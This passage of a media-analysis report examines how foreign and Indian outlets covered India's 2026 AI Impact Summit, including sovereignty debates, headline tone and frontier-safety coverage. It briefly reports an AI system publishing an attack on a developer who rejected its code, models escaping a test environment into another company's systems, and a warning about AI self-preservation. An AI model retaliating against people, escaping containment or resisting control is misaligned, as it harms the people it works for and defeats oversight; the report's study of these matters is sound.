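In American business and news magazines, the countries afraid of relying on American technology were mainly rich ones. Donald Trump had threatened to take Greenland by force from Denmark, an American ally, and Perrigo described allies reconsidering their dependence on American technology and defence. In Fortune, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that countries without a trustworthy partner should be "preparing Plan B". Arthur Mensch of Mistral argued that every government and hospital relying on AI needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mensch has a commercial interest in this warning because he sells an alternative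 to American models, but anyone who rents a system from abroad does face the danger he described.

In this version of the story, unequal access separates the United States and China from all other countries, rich or poor. Nolan wrote that the two countries control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure; Jett and Perlo, for NBC News, put the two countries' share of computing power at about 85 per cent. On either figure, France and Uganda are both outsiders, but they have very different budgets, and a European plan for independence could leave African countries choosing among three foreign suppliers instead of two.

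The Independent's *Can India become the third pole in global AI dominance?* (2026) takes the phrase "third pole" from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who had written on LinkedIn that it seemed "just about possible" for a coalition of middle powers to become one. The British newspaper's headline applies the phrase to India alone. The article also states that the declaration "commits signatories" to the democratic diffusion of AI, although they had only taken note of a charter with that name.

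The Independent and Fortune both quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark that Americans underestimated the effect of the Greenland crisis. Because the two reports quote the same researcher, they are weaker evidence of the mood in New Delhi than they seem. Macron did make a similar point on stage, saying France did not want to depend on a wholly American or wholly Chinese model.

The reports also recorded incompatible ideas of AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on:

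- **Kratsios**, for the White House, told the summit that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology", which he expected to be American.
- **Mensch** thought it required control of the switch.
- **Rishi Bal**, who runs BharatGen, a government-backed group building Indian language models, told The Independent that it meant guaranteed access and knowing what had gone into a system. He added that today's leading models "speak like West Coast America".
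- **Priya Vora** of the Digital Impact Alliance told Devex, a news service for aid and development workers, that computing power would not matter "unless you're pointing AI at real problems".

India could satisfy Kratsios by buying American systems and still fail Mensch's test completely. Jett and Perlo reported that another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, caused some annoyance during the week by saying that allies should build on American technology as the "bedrock".

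On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to protect supplies of chips and critical minerals. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of India as an independent third force. Nolan called it a boon for the United States, while The New York Times listed it among several bets India was making at once. The Independent did not mention it. Ratna's opinion article for Fox Business, *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, treated the summit's emphasis on adoption as an opening for America in its competition with China, and development as a means to American influence.

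Some foreign writers still thought India had succeeded in its role. Reema Bhattacharya, a risk analyst, told Bloomberg that claiming to lead the Global South was different from looking like its leader, and that the organisers had "achieved what they wanted to achieve". In the same report, reprinted by The News, she warned that India could become a "data colony" whose most valuable work happens elsewhere. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, told Jett and Perlo that India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of a two-way race. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, was the least hopeful expert. He told Perrigo that frontier AI is so concentrated in America, and to a lesser extent China, that nothing forces either country to listen to anyone else.

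### India's rules at home

The German broadcaster DW compared India's promises abroad with its laws at home. Murali Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, reported that new Indian rules on AI-generated content took effect on 20 February, as the summit's official programme was ending. The rules gave social media platforms three hours to remove material that the authorities had flagged, or two if it was sexual. Prateek Waghre, a researcher, expected platforms to remove more content to meet the deadlines, at the expense of Indians' rights. Pawan Duggal, a lawyer, worried instead about too little regulation, because the main law governing AI dates from 2000 and has no clear rules on who is liable when a system causes harm.

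Both of these criticisms can be right, since a government can be quick to remove speech and slow to protect people from faulty AI. DW was unusual in making either the centre of a summit report. It mainly presented the problem as the state's use of its own power, rather than India's lack of chips or American dominance.

DW's Krishnan also quoted the digital rights lawyer Apar Gupta, who called such summits "political theater" when their agendas don't match their promises of democratisation. Before the event began, Gupta had expressed a similar view in *India's AI Impact Summit promises little more than spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), which the American site Tech Policy Press published on 15 February. The article described how workers had smartened up the road to the venue while the authorities evicted homeless people living beside it. TIME later mentioned the eviction, as did Thorbecke, whose column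 contrasted it with hotel rooms costing up to $33,000 a night.

### Were the headlines patronising?

Shailaja Bajpai, ThePrint's readers' editor, thought Indian readers would find many of the foreign headlines "somewhat patronising". Her article *Foreign media isn’t convinced of India’s AI dreams. Patronising headlines tell all* (2026) gave as examples Bloomberg's "India Can't Spectacle Its Way to AI Power", the Financial Times' "India's AI ambitions hit limits at global summit" and the headline in The Economist's print edition, "Artificially Inflated". She found The New York Times gentler. She summarised the general message as being that India was punching above its weight.

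Bajpai's criticism is narrower than her headline suggests. She summed up the foreign verdict as a list of India's strengths followed by "you still have a long way to go", then wrote "All true". She also agreed with The Economist about VIPs and thought most people living in Delhi would too.

The complaint about tone has some merit. "Artificially Inflated" is a joke at India's expense, and a reader who saw only that would miss the magazine's view that India will have an important role in how people adopt AI. The Bloomberg headline fairly summarizes Thorbecke's conclusion but leaves out her admiration for the students she met, whose optimism she called contagious. ThePrint reprinted the column under a headline that began with "India can sell its vision", which put the concession first and removed much of the supposed condescension without changing the argument.

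It is harder to show that foreign editors treated India worse than they would another host. Britain and France are also far behind the United States and China in computing power, so a natural test would be to compare these headlines with those about the Bletchley and Paris summits, but Bajpai did not do this. Indian outlets also made similar criticisms. The Economist, Perrigo and Nolan compared the summit to a trade show or trade fair, and so did the Indian site BOOM and a columnist in The Wire. The Wire's *India's AI vibrancy is real* quoted The Economist's description of India as a "bystander in the race to develop frontier models" and largely agreed with it. Bajpai's own page carried a link to a ThePrint article whose headline was ruder than anything she quoted from abroad, describing today's India as having "intelligence, competence in short supply".

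Several of the harshest articles in foreign outlets also came from writers in New Delhi. Bose and Dutta filed from there, as did Krishnan for DW, and Gupta regularly travels the road whose clean-up he described. Newslaundry's *Media can't kill India's colonial mindset if it bows before VIPs* (2026) agreed with The Economist about privilege. It argued that the treatment of VIPs bothered foreign visitors, who were used to protests like the Youth Congress one and had not found it embarrassing. Its title directed the accusation of a colonial attitude at India's own media.

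Bajpai made a better point when she observed that the foreign press was interested in India's economic and technological assets, and in where the country succeeded or fell short. Most Western reports did measure India by chips, models, data centres and investment, and seldom followed a farmer or patient to find out whether an AI tool worked. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit begins* called the event an "all-purpose trade show", then listed diagnostic tools, systems for small farmers and software in Indian languages. Those exhibits were commercial versions of the development agenda, and a journalist who dismissed them as a trade show could easily miss the chance to test that agenda.

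An American newsletter accepted the host's account more fully than any of these outlets did. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a "decisive shift from focusing on theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits". NewsBharati, an Indian outlet, had praised the summit in very similar terms.

### Aid workers, investors and African officials

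Devex came closest to covering development as a subject in its own right. It focused on who gets to shape AI and looked at particular projects. Digital Green, a non-profit, runs an assistant called FarmerChat that gives small farmers spoken advice in 15 languages. Rocket Learning sends tips and training to parents and day-care workers over WhatsApp. Specialists wanted proof that such tools worked. Iqbal Dhaliwal of the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, said nobody could know which technologies were doing good and which were doing harm without measuring their effects.

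The Devex article also includes a more radical question than most of the coverage did. "I don't see why the technology can't slow down," said Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, who asked whose view of the world's pace everyone was listening to. Governments of poorer countries usually hear that they must hurry to catch up, and Adams was suggesting that someone else had chosen the speed. Devex did not pursue the idea. It also credited the declaration with promising equitable and human-centric AI, though the signatories had not used those words.

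African Business was more confident. It presented African countries as both a market and a source of inventions, since products made for patchy infrastructure, many languages and low incomes could sell elsewhere. It treated rules on data storage and bias as business matters that affect costs and market access. India appeared as a natural partner with similar needs, but the article centred on Africa. It ended with the continent taking its seat "at the global AI table", whereas Nalwoga (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, saw a missed opportunity.

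The South African opinion writer Phasha contrasted India with Africa, a distinction within the Global South that Indian officials seldom made. In the article that IANS presented as foreign opinion, Phasha described India as having talent, public digital systems and large private investments, and Africa as having poor infrastructure, too few skills and a dependence on imported technology. Without investment, Phasha argued, Africa's young population could become a burden instead of an advantage. India's progress therefore does not prove that other poor countries can follow.

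Much of ITWeb Africa's report probably came from India, although it looks like independent African approval. The Indian news agency ANI had already quoted the same officials from Uganda and Ghana on 16 February, in *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026* (Adhana, 2026). ITWeb Africa's opening also puts the Global South at "centre stage", and its quotations are tidier versions of ANI's. One change goes beyond tidying. ANI's article said in its own words that the Ghanaian official Maxwell Ababio was "expressing optimism for deeper collaboration", but ITWeb Africa quotes Ababio himself as saying there is "a clear appetite for deeper collaboration".

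The South African site may have interviewed him separately. But it cited The Economic Times of India elsewhere in the report, and the simpler explanation is that it got Indian agency copy through an Indian newspaper. Either way, the officials' interest in partnership was genuine. Uganda's representative told ANI that her country lacked computing power and wanted help.

Swaika (2026) made the case for the summit in *Global South voices can shape artificial intelligence agenda*, published in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard on 10 February. Swaika wrote as an organiser, having helped to convene a forum in Nairobi the previous month with Microsoft and a Kenyan government office. TV BRICS, a media network that covers the BRICS countries, announced in *Artificial intelligence for all* (2026) that the geography of AI was shifting towards the Global South, and a South African site republished the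 article.

### The Gulf, Pakistan and China

Some newspapers in the Gulf and Pakistan ran Western reports. Oman Observer reprinted The New York Times, Khaleej Times and Dawn ran AFP's account of the declaration, and The News in Pakistan carried Bloomberg's report. The headline in The News called the summit chaotic, but the report also credited Modi, who is unpopular in Pakistan, with "a forceful demonstration of the country's influence". Reprints show what editors thought worth using, but not what local reporters would have written. None of these examples comes from Latin America, so they don't show what Brazilians read about the summit, which their president attended during a state visit.

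Chinese and Western commentators blamed different countries for the imbalance in AI. Before the summit, *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers*, in the state-run Global Times, presented the invitation as part of India's attempt to balance the big technology powers. Afterwards Liu Wei, a Beijing academic, told the newspaper that India was helping to challenge developed countries' "long-standing dominance in AI", according to ThePrint. This wording implicitly puts China on India's side, since China calls itself a developing country, whereas TIME and Fortune had treated it as one of the two dominant powers.

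A podcast by Chinese academics, Fudan University's *The Global South's Voice in AI Governance* (2026), used similar terms. Its introduction lists "technological monopolies and the digital divide" as the challenges, and includes the question of how to keep poorer countries' pursuit of sovereign AI from turning into protectionism. This concern is natural for a country with AI to export, and would have been familiar to Kratsios.

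Some of the praise in foreign outlets came from India's own government. Its consul general in Shanghai, Pratik Mathur, wrote an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin Global describing the summit as a statement of strategic intent. ANI then reported the article to Indian readers, as in The Tribune's *India emerging as global AI system-builder* (2026), and gave the diplomat's name and office in the headline. IANS's *AI Summit positions India as bridge-builder between Global South and West* (2026) was vaguer about whose view it was reporting. It opened by saying that the summit "is being seen as refreshingly different" from discussions in America and Europe, and its evidence was an article in an online publication called One World Outlook. Five days later IANS did the same with Phasha.

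### How the judgements compare

The table lists outlets by where they are based. The last column gives each outlet's view of India's claim to lead, whether in AI itself or on behalf of the Global South.

| Outlet | Country | Main theme | Judgement of India's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, quoted by ThePrint | Britain | Trade show, missing chips, VIP privilege | Fanciful as a superpower, important as a market |
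| Financial Times, Kaushik | Britain | India's limits and American resistance | Ambition exceeds capacity |
| The Independent | Britain | A third pole in AI | Possible but unproven |
| Reuters Breakingviews, Bose and Dutta | Britain | Jobs | A missed chance to lead |
| Bloomberg Opinion, reprinted by ThePrint | United States | Consumer or producer | Real talent, too little research and infrastructure |
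| Bloomberg news, reprinted by The News | United States | Influence and its limits | Persuasive as a voice, behind as a builder |
| The New York Times, reprinted by Oman Observer | United States | Diplomacy between two giants | A sensible strategy for a country with no clear lead |
| TIME, Perrigo | United States | Middle powers' dependence | Doubtful while computing power stays elsewhere |
| Fortune, Nolan | United States | Middle powers and investment | Won money, but no clear path to shaping AI |
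| NBC News, Jett and Perlo | United States | An alternative to the two-way race | Sympathetic, with reservations about capacity |
| Devex | United States | Who shapes AI for development | A real alternative, if the tools prove useful |
| DW, Krishnan | Germany | Rules and rights at home | More modest than the display suggested |
| ITWeb Africa | South Africa | Partnership and shared learning | Accepted without challenge |
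| Sunday Independent, Phasha | South Africa | The gap between North and South | Strong for India, uncertain for Africa |
| African Business | Pan-African readership | Investment and African innovation | A natural partner, with Africa as a leader too |
| Global Times, also quoted by ThePrint | China | Balancing powers and challenging rich countries | Approving |

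## Whether frontier safety appeared in the coverage

Frontier safety appeared in the news from New Delhi, sometimes in the headline. AFP opened one story with a warning that an "arms race" between AI companies could wipe out humanity. Indian and foreign reporters quoted Sam Altman's forecast that early superintelligence, or AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work, might be only a couple of years away.

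When frontier safety appeared in the coverage, a visitor had nearly always raised it, either an executive on stage or a scientist in an interview. The reporter relayed the remark and returned to investment or jobs. Stories about what governments had agreed mentioned safety only in a phrase or not at all. Journalists seem seldom to have asked Indian officials about it, and the best example of one doing so dates from before the summit.

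### What an organiser said beforehand

Transformer, which covers AI policy, published *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* the week before the summit. The writer thought the summits had strayed from their original purpose, and described safety as "the sole focus of the first two summits" but "now just one among many" themes. This slightly overstates the earlier focus on safety, because the Seoul agenda also included innovation and sharing AI's benefits. The writer still expected New Delhi to neglect safety less than Paris had.

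This modest hope rested on a comment by Abhishek Singh, the head of the government's IndiaAI programme, who told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". The working group on Safe and Trusted AI, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, was preparing the Trusted AI Commons and a "global governance framework for AI". Transformer could find out very little about the framework, and the summit's declaration included only the Commons.

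Singh also explained why frontier risk got less attention than before. "The conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park," he said. He acknowledged risks, citing Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but argued that in two years "the worst has not come true".

The governments at Bletchley had said that the most capable models had the potential for catastrophic harm, but had not predicted a catastrophe by 2026. Two years without one count against anyone who did expect it by then, although experience with weaker models is a poor guide to stronger ones. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned the previous week that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

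The article also raised the possibility that the subject might make headlines in India, as it had in January when chief executives at the Davos meeting warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can).

### Altman's speech in four reports

On 19 February, the leaders' day, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei gave their forecasts in a hall that Perrigo described in TIME as more than half empty, because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice. Most people who heard about the forecasts therefore did so through journalists.

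According to the machine-generated transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away. He added that data centres could contain more of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028 than exists outside them. He called this an extraordinary statement and acknowledged that OpenAI could be wrong.

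Altman argued that AI should be democratised, because control by one company or country "could lead to ruin". He wanted safety to include society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, as well as the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). For example, he said freely available biological models could help people create new pathogens. Near the end he said the world might need "something like the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

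Reporters covered different parts of the speech. The table compares Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026); *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) from The Core, an Indian business site; an AFP story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper; and Perrigo's TIME article.

| Part of Altman's speech | Outlook India | The Core | The Standard (AFP) | Perrigo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early superintelligence within a few years | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
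| A body like the IAEA | Yes | Yes, without naming the agency | Yes | No |
| The danger of concentrated power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New pathogens | No | No | No | No |
| Unsolved alignment problems | No | No | No | No |

All four kept the warning about concentrated power, which also suited the summit best. Altman's remedy was to democratise AI, and "Democratizing AI Resources" was one of the summit's seven chakras. The organisers meant fair access to the resources for building AI, while Altman also meant preventing "cemented totalitarian control". A reader could easily have thought he was endorsing the organisers' programme.

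None of the four reports mentioned pathogens, which were Altman's most specific example of catastrophic misuse and one of the fears that had brought governments to Bletchley. AFP mentioned them two days later in its report on the declaration, although the declaration itself does not mention them.

AFP's story in The Standard opens with Altman telling the conference that the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI, but in the speech this was a proviso he added after a long argument for spreading power widely. The story then illustrates the need for stronger action with job disruption, sexualised deepfakes and online scams. Without the forecast of superintelligence, the comparison with nuclear inspectors makes little sense, since few people would propose that kind of inspection to deal with scams.

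Outlook India gave much more of the reasoning and put the forecast in its third paragraph. Its headline said Altman was calling for a "Global AI Regulator", which is stronger than the "international coordination" he asked for. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, traces the idea to a proposal OpenAI made in mid-2023.

None of the four quoted anyone who doubted the forecast, although Perrigo wrote that Altman "claimed" it. Altman's company sells this technology, and on the same day it announced a data-centre plan with the Indian firm TCS. His forecast was both a warning and advertising, and an independent researcher could have helped readers judge how much weight to give it. The White House rejected global governance of AI, as Kratsios said in Delhi the next day, and this was the obvious political obstacle to Altman's proposal for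 an AI version of the IAEA. Perrigo and AFP both quoted Kratsios on this, but neither connected it with the proposal.

### Hassabis on stage and on television

Demis Hassabis was more specific about danger in an interview than in his speech. In the keynote, which Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026) transcribes, he said AGI was on the horizon, "maybe within the next five years", and that he expected it to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He asked for humility, guardrails and monitoring systems but did not name a specific danger. Much of the speech was about science, the talent he had met in Bengaluru and Google's partnership with Reliance.

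Bloomberg Television got a clearer answer from Hassabis while he was in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation*, taken from Bloomberg, reports that he identified two kinds of risk. People could use helpful technology to do harm, and increasingly independent systems could end up "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them". He was describing, in milder words, misuse and loss of control, the dangers that the British hosts had singled out in 2023. He also doubted that existing institutions were strong enough, and wanted at least minimum international standards for how companies deploy AI.

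A guest speaking on the host's stage, between announcements of partnerships, has little reason to list possible catastrophes, but an interviewer can ask about them. Deccan Chronicle's readers got the more specific warning because an American broadcaster had asked and the paper chose to print the answer under a headline about risk.

Reports of the keynote could draw only on what he said in it, and two headlines fairly reflected different parts of the speech. Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* put his caution in the headline. The article also referred to "the advent of Artificial General Intelligence or AGI now", as if AGI had already arrived, though his five-year estimate appears further down. The news agency ANI's story, which Lokmat Times ran as *AI's "humble beginnings" to a tool for scientific discovery* (2026), emphasised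 the benefits instead.

Perrigo noticed that Hassabis's estimate had apparently halved, since a year earlier he had expected AGI within five to ten years. This was probably the most newsworthy thing about the remark, and a reporter who didn't know the background would have missed it.

### Russell's "Russian roulette"

The week's most complete story about catastrophic risk was an AFP interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns on AI safety. Katie Forster spoke to him at the summit on 17 February. NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026) performs all four functions Entman attributed to frames. In it, the problem is that AI systems might take control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage". The cause is a race that no company can leave by itself. The judgement is that governments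 are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private firms gamble with everyone's life. The remedy is for world leaders to act together.

Russell believes that the chief executives of the main companies in the AI race all understand the danger and would like to "disarm", but that investors would fire any who did so alone. If he is right, appeals to the companies' consciences will achieve little, and a summit of governments is the right place to raise the matter. "And so that's why I'm here," he said. He said some executives had told him this privately, which readers cannot check, and others had admitted it in public. He also said Altman was on record as saying AI could lead to human extinction.

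Even this story changes subject about halfway down, turning to India's hopes of $200 billion in investment, then to falling share prices at Indian outsourcing firms, and then to young people's dislike of AI that does their thinking for them. It includes no reply to Russell from any company or government, and it cites Vaishnaw only for the investment figure.

Outlets in several countries used the interview. Fortune (2026) built its own story on the quotations the next day. The Jakarta Post ran the AFP piece on 19 February under an even blunter headline, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (Forster, 2026). NDTV printed the piece in full and celebrated India's "AI For All" vision four days later, though a reader may have seen only one of these frames. The articles based on the interview all depend on one reporter's conversation with one scientist, so they are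 weak evidence that newsrooms in several countries took up the question independently.

By the weekend, news reports were instead quoting Russell as an outside expert who cautiously welcomed the summit's commitments. AFP's story on the declaration, in Khaleej Times, quoted him near the end as saying that Saturday's commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that what mattered most was having any at all. Nolan quoted a nearly identical remark in Fortune, but as a response to the AI companies' voluntary commitments from Thursday. Russell may have been referring to both sets of commitments. In both reports he went on to call for binding agreements, but neither report mentioned his fear of extinction.

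On a television programme at the summit, Russell also described a case in which a man rejected some code from an AI system and the system responded by publishing an attack on him. This is a small but relevant example of software acting against people in a way nobody had asked for. Kerala Kaumudi's *'Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer'* (2026) reported the remark, but opened by saying that AI was now "working on its own, surpassing human capabilities" and insulting a developer "with a sense of revenge". The article did cover frontier safety, but a plainer report would have helped readers more.

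### Bengio in a traffic jam

Nolan's account of the summit's disorder opens with Yoshua Bengio but mentions none of the findings of the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs. Governments commissioned the report after Bletchley to review the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, was due to discuss it at the Canadian Embassy, but he spent 45 minutes at a roadblock and ended up addressing the guests by a blurry video link, though he did reach Modi's dinner. The article then moves on to other people's traffic problems.

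BOOM's newsletter later gave the episode a more pointed meaning. It called the report one of the most substantive documents on AI governance in circulation, said that Bengio "never made it to the main stage", and then turned straight to the traffic. But the roadblock kept him from a side event and can't explain why he had no place in the main programme. BOOM also placed Bengio himself at the embassy, whereas Nolan had placed only his audience there. The traffic gave reporters an anecdote, but his absence from the main programme is better evidence of the organisers' priorities.

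On 18 February, Bengio discussed the future of frontier AI with Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, and warned that AI would be able to do most human cognitive tasks "in a matter of years, not decades". He also gave Nolan an interview, and she used his remark about a "Plan B" in her other article. Fortune's two mentions of Bengio, one of the world's best-known voices on catastrophic risk, were about his being late and his views on dependence.

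### Meetings about safety, and who wrote them up

The talk with Tallinn was part of a four-day series of events on frontier safety by AI Safety Connect, an organisation that brings governments, companies and researchers together on the subject. It held a closed briefing on 17 February, a full-day event for about 250 people on the 18th and an industry evening at the Imperial Hotel on the 19th. The series ended on the 20th with the ministerial panel on international coordination, which was part of the official programme.

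The coverage came mainly from the agency ANI and the trade press, and some of it was the organisers' own account. *Industry leaders discuss AI safety responsibility in New Delhi event* (2026), ANI's story about the industry evening in Asianet Newsable, attributes its information to "a release" three times. ANI's story about the full-day meeting, also in Asianet Newsable, credits no release, so its origin is uncertain. It reads like a release, though, because every quotation comes from a speaker on the platform, nobody disagrees, and it closes with a notice of the organisation's next events, much as the other story does. Such articles are useful for finding out what speakers said, but they don't show that an editor thought frontier safety was news.

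DGA Group, the advisory firm whose analysis traced how "safety" disappeared from the names in the declaration, co-hosted the industry evening. It was therefore not a detached observer, though that doesn't make its account wrong.

Speakers' remarks at these meetings suggest that development and frontier safety do not belong to opposing camps. Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister, told the full-day meeting that middle powers "are not powerless spectators". Amitabh Kant, India's former chief negotiator at the G20, told the same audience that AI was "not fit for purpose" if women, farmers and students did not use it. At the hotel, Duddilla Sridhar Babu, the technology minister of the southern state of Telangana, denied that the Global South was "waiting for safety standards to be written elsewhere" and said his state was writing them for 40 million people.

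The organisers were less satisfied. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of such summits. Hours after Vaishnaw announced the companies' commitments, Hodes welcomed them but said they "do not yet address the hard questions", such as how companies assess risks before releasing a model. A reporter could have asked Vaishnaw about this when he briefed the press the next day.

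Voice&Data (2026), an Indian technology magazine, covered the closed briefing and, unlike most general news reports, distinguished immediate harms from frontier risk. It reported that Nicolas Miailhe, the other co-founder, thought India faced both. The immediate harms were misinformation, synthetic content, risks to children, lost jobs and opaque algorithms. The frontier risk came from the race towards AGI and superintelligence, which he thought India "cannot afford to ignore". The magazine praised the briefing for addressing both together, unlike earlier gatherings with their "end-of-the-world" narratives.

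### Eleven reports, paragraph by paragraph

Miailhe's distinction is needed to judge the coverage because journalists use "safety" for both kinds of problem. The risks that Brakel told Nolan had stayed "in the corridors" included child safety, national security and loss of control. The Core put job losses and control of autonomous systems under one subheading. A search for "safety" would find both articles but wouldn't show how much either contained about frontier AI.

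The table therefore applies a narrower test to eleven reports from 19 to 23 February, six from Indian outlets and five from foreign ones. "Clear" means that the report presents severe harm from the most capable systems, or the work of preventing it, as a matter of concern. "Slight" means a passing reference or a general call for caution that doesn't mention such harm. Deepfakes, scams, child safety, jobs, surveillance and electricity do not count. The table includes reports already described and two more Indian stories about the declaration, one by the news agency PTI, published by The Week as *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and one by Deccan Chronicle.

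| Report | Frontier risk | Who raises it | How far down | Does anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Indian outlets** | | | | |
| Outlook India, 19 February | Clear | Altman | 2nd paragraph of 15 | No |
| The Core, 19 February | Clear | Altman, Vishal Sikka, Amodei | Forecast in 2nd paragraph, control in 15th of 20 | No |
| Outlook Business, 19 February | Slight | Hassabis | Headline | No |
| Asianet Newsable (ANI), 20 February | Clear | AI Safety Connect and its guests | 1st paragraph | No |
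| The Week (PTI), 21 February | Slight | PTI, describing earlier summits | 19th paragraph of 27 | Only PTI itself |
| Deccan Chronicle, 21 February | None | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Foreign outlets** | | | | |
| The Standard (AFP), 19 February | Slight | Altman | 2nd paragraph | No |
| Perrigo, 20 February | Clear | Perrigo, then Altman and Hassabis | 2nd paragraph, then 13th of 21 | No |
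| Khaleej Times (AFP), 21 February | Clear | AFP, then Russell | 15th paragraph of 28 | No |
| Nolan on the outcome, 23 February | Clear | Brakel | 20th paragraph of 26 | No |
| Nolan on the disorder, 23 February | Slight | Nolan, naming Bengio's report | 2nd paragraph | No |

Six of the eleven reports clearly cover frontier risk, four mention it slightly and one leaves it out. Indian and foreign outlets differ little, with three of the clear cases each. The kind of story seems to matter more than the outlet's country. Reports of a speech or a safety event mention frontier risk near the top because the speaker made it prominent. The four reports mainly about official outcomes mention it more than halfway down or not at all.

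Some of these judgements are debatable. The Standard's report would count as a clear reference to frontier safety for anyone who thinks that mentioning "ruin" and a nuclear-style agency is enough. Outlook Business quotes Hassabis on making sure AI systems "serve the purposes that we want", which most readers would not recognise as the control problem, though a specialist would. The Core reports that Sikka, the founder of the AI company Vianai, described safety as an existential issue and warned that swarms of AI agents could behave unpredictably. His remarks are a clear reference, but they come after long passages on productivity.

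None of the reports quotes anyone who disputes the danger, estimates its likelihood or explains what a government plans to do about it. Perrigo quoted people on why global coordination was unlikely, but they discussed power and incentives, not whether Altman's forecast was right. PTI came closest to a reply in The Week, writing that earlier summits put "significant emphasis on frontier risks" and that India then "widened the lens" to development and practical uses. This presents frontier risk as a topic of previous years. It also credits the Paris summit with emphasizing a subject that Transformer's writer accused it of dropping.

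Technology executives raised frontier risk in five of the eleven reports, but no minister in India's national government raised it in any. Journalists may not have asked ministers about it, or may have asked and got no answer they could use.

The totals can't be used to estimate what share of all coverage mentioned frontier risk, because the eleven reports turned up in searches, and searches on this subject tend to find articles that mention it. The five foreign reports came from only three newsrooms, since AFP supplied two and Nolan wrote two more. All eleven reports are in English. The date range also excludes Russell's AFP interview, which first appeared on the 17th and would have been the clearest example of frontier risk in the coverage.

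### When the companies asked to slow down

Frontier safety returned to the Indian press later in the year because AI companies' own executives were asking for restraint. In September the leaders of the BRICS countries met in New Delhi. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion article in the Indian daily The Pioneer, MK (2026) complained that their declaration recognised the risks of AI but proposed no limits on frontier development. Amodei had by then called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had supported him. OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

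Singh had argued in February that the worst had not come true. MK answered that governments should not base policy on one researcher's worst case, but should not wait for it either when failures were already happening. The article called for a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed thresholds for further testing. It also argued, in the language of the Global South, that countries without frontier laboratories deserved a say before they had to absorb the disruption. The Telangana minister had come close to making that argument in February.

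The older view persisted. On 1 October, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reported analysts' opinion that India was not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern. Six weeks later, Russell was back in New Delhi at a conference run by the Hindustan Times. He said that systems trained on human data might learn self-preservation and take "pre-emptive" action against people. The newspaper put the warning in its headline, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026).

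## What larger counts of AI news can add

Measuring how common frontier safety was in the news would take thousands of articles collected by a fixed rule, rather than eleven reports that turned up in searches. Two studies from 2025 did this for AI news in general and included India, but their newest articles are more than a year older than the summit. They are useful mainly as a rough baseline for how often news sites were already writing about catastrophic risk.

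### Six countries, seven kinds of risk

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared English-language news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They searched GDELT, a database of online news, for articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 40 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". The search returned 921,057 links. They kept 178,172 from recognised news outlets but could download only 31,252, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages.

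The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to pick out articles that described an effect of AI, write a sentence about each harm, and put each harm into one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The model identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The researchers compared its choices with their own for 300 articles and 300 harms, using a score that has a maximum of 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 0.82 for picking out articles and 0.90 for choosing categories.

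The percentages below are shares of the articles that reported at least one harm, and one article could count in several categories. The last column is each country's total number of harms divided by its number of articles.

| Country | Articles | News sites | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | System safety, failures and limitations | Harms per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
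| United States | 7,983 | 69 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.1% | 3.0 |
| Britain | 2,114 | 18 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 18.9% | 3.1 |
| India | 1,255 | 4 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 14.8% | 2.6 |
| Australia | 561 | 7 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 14.4% | 3.1 |
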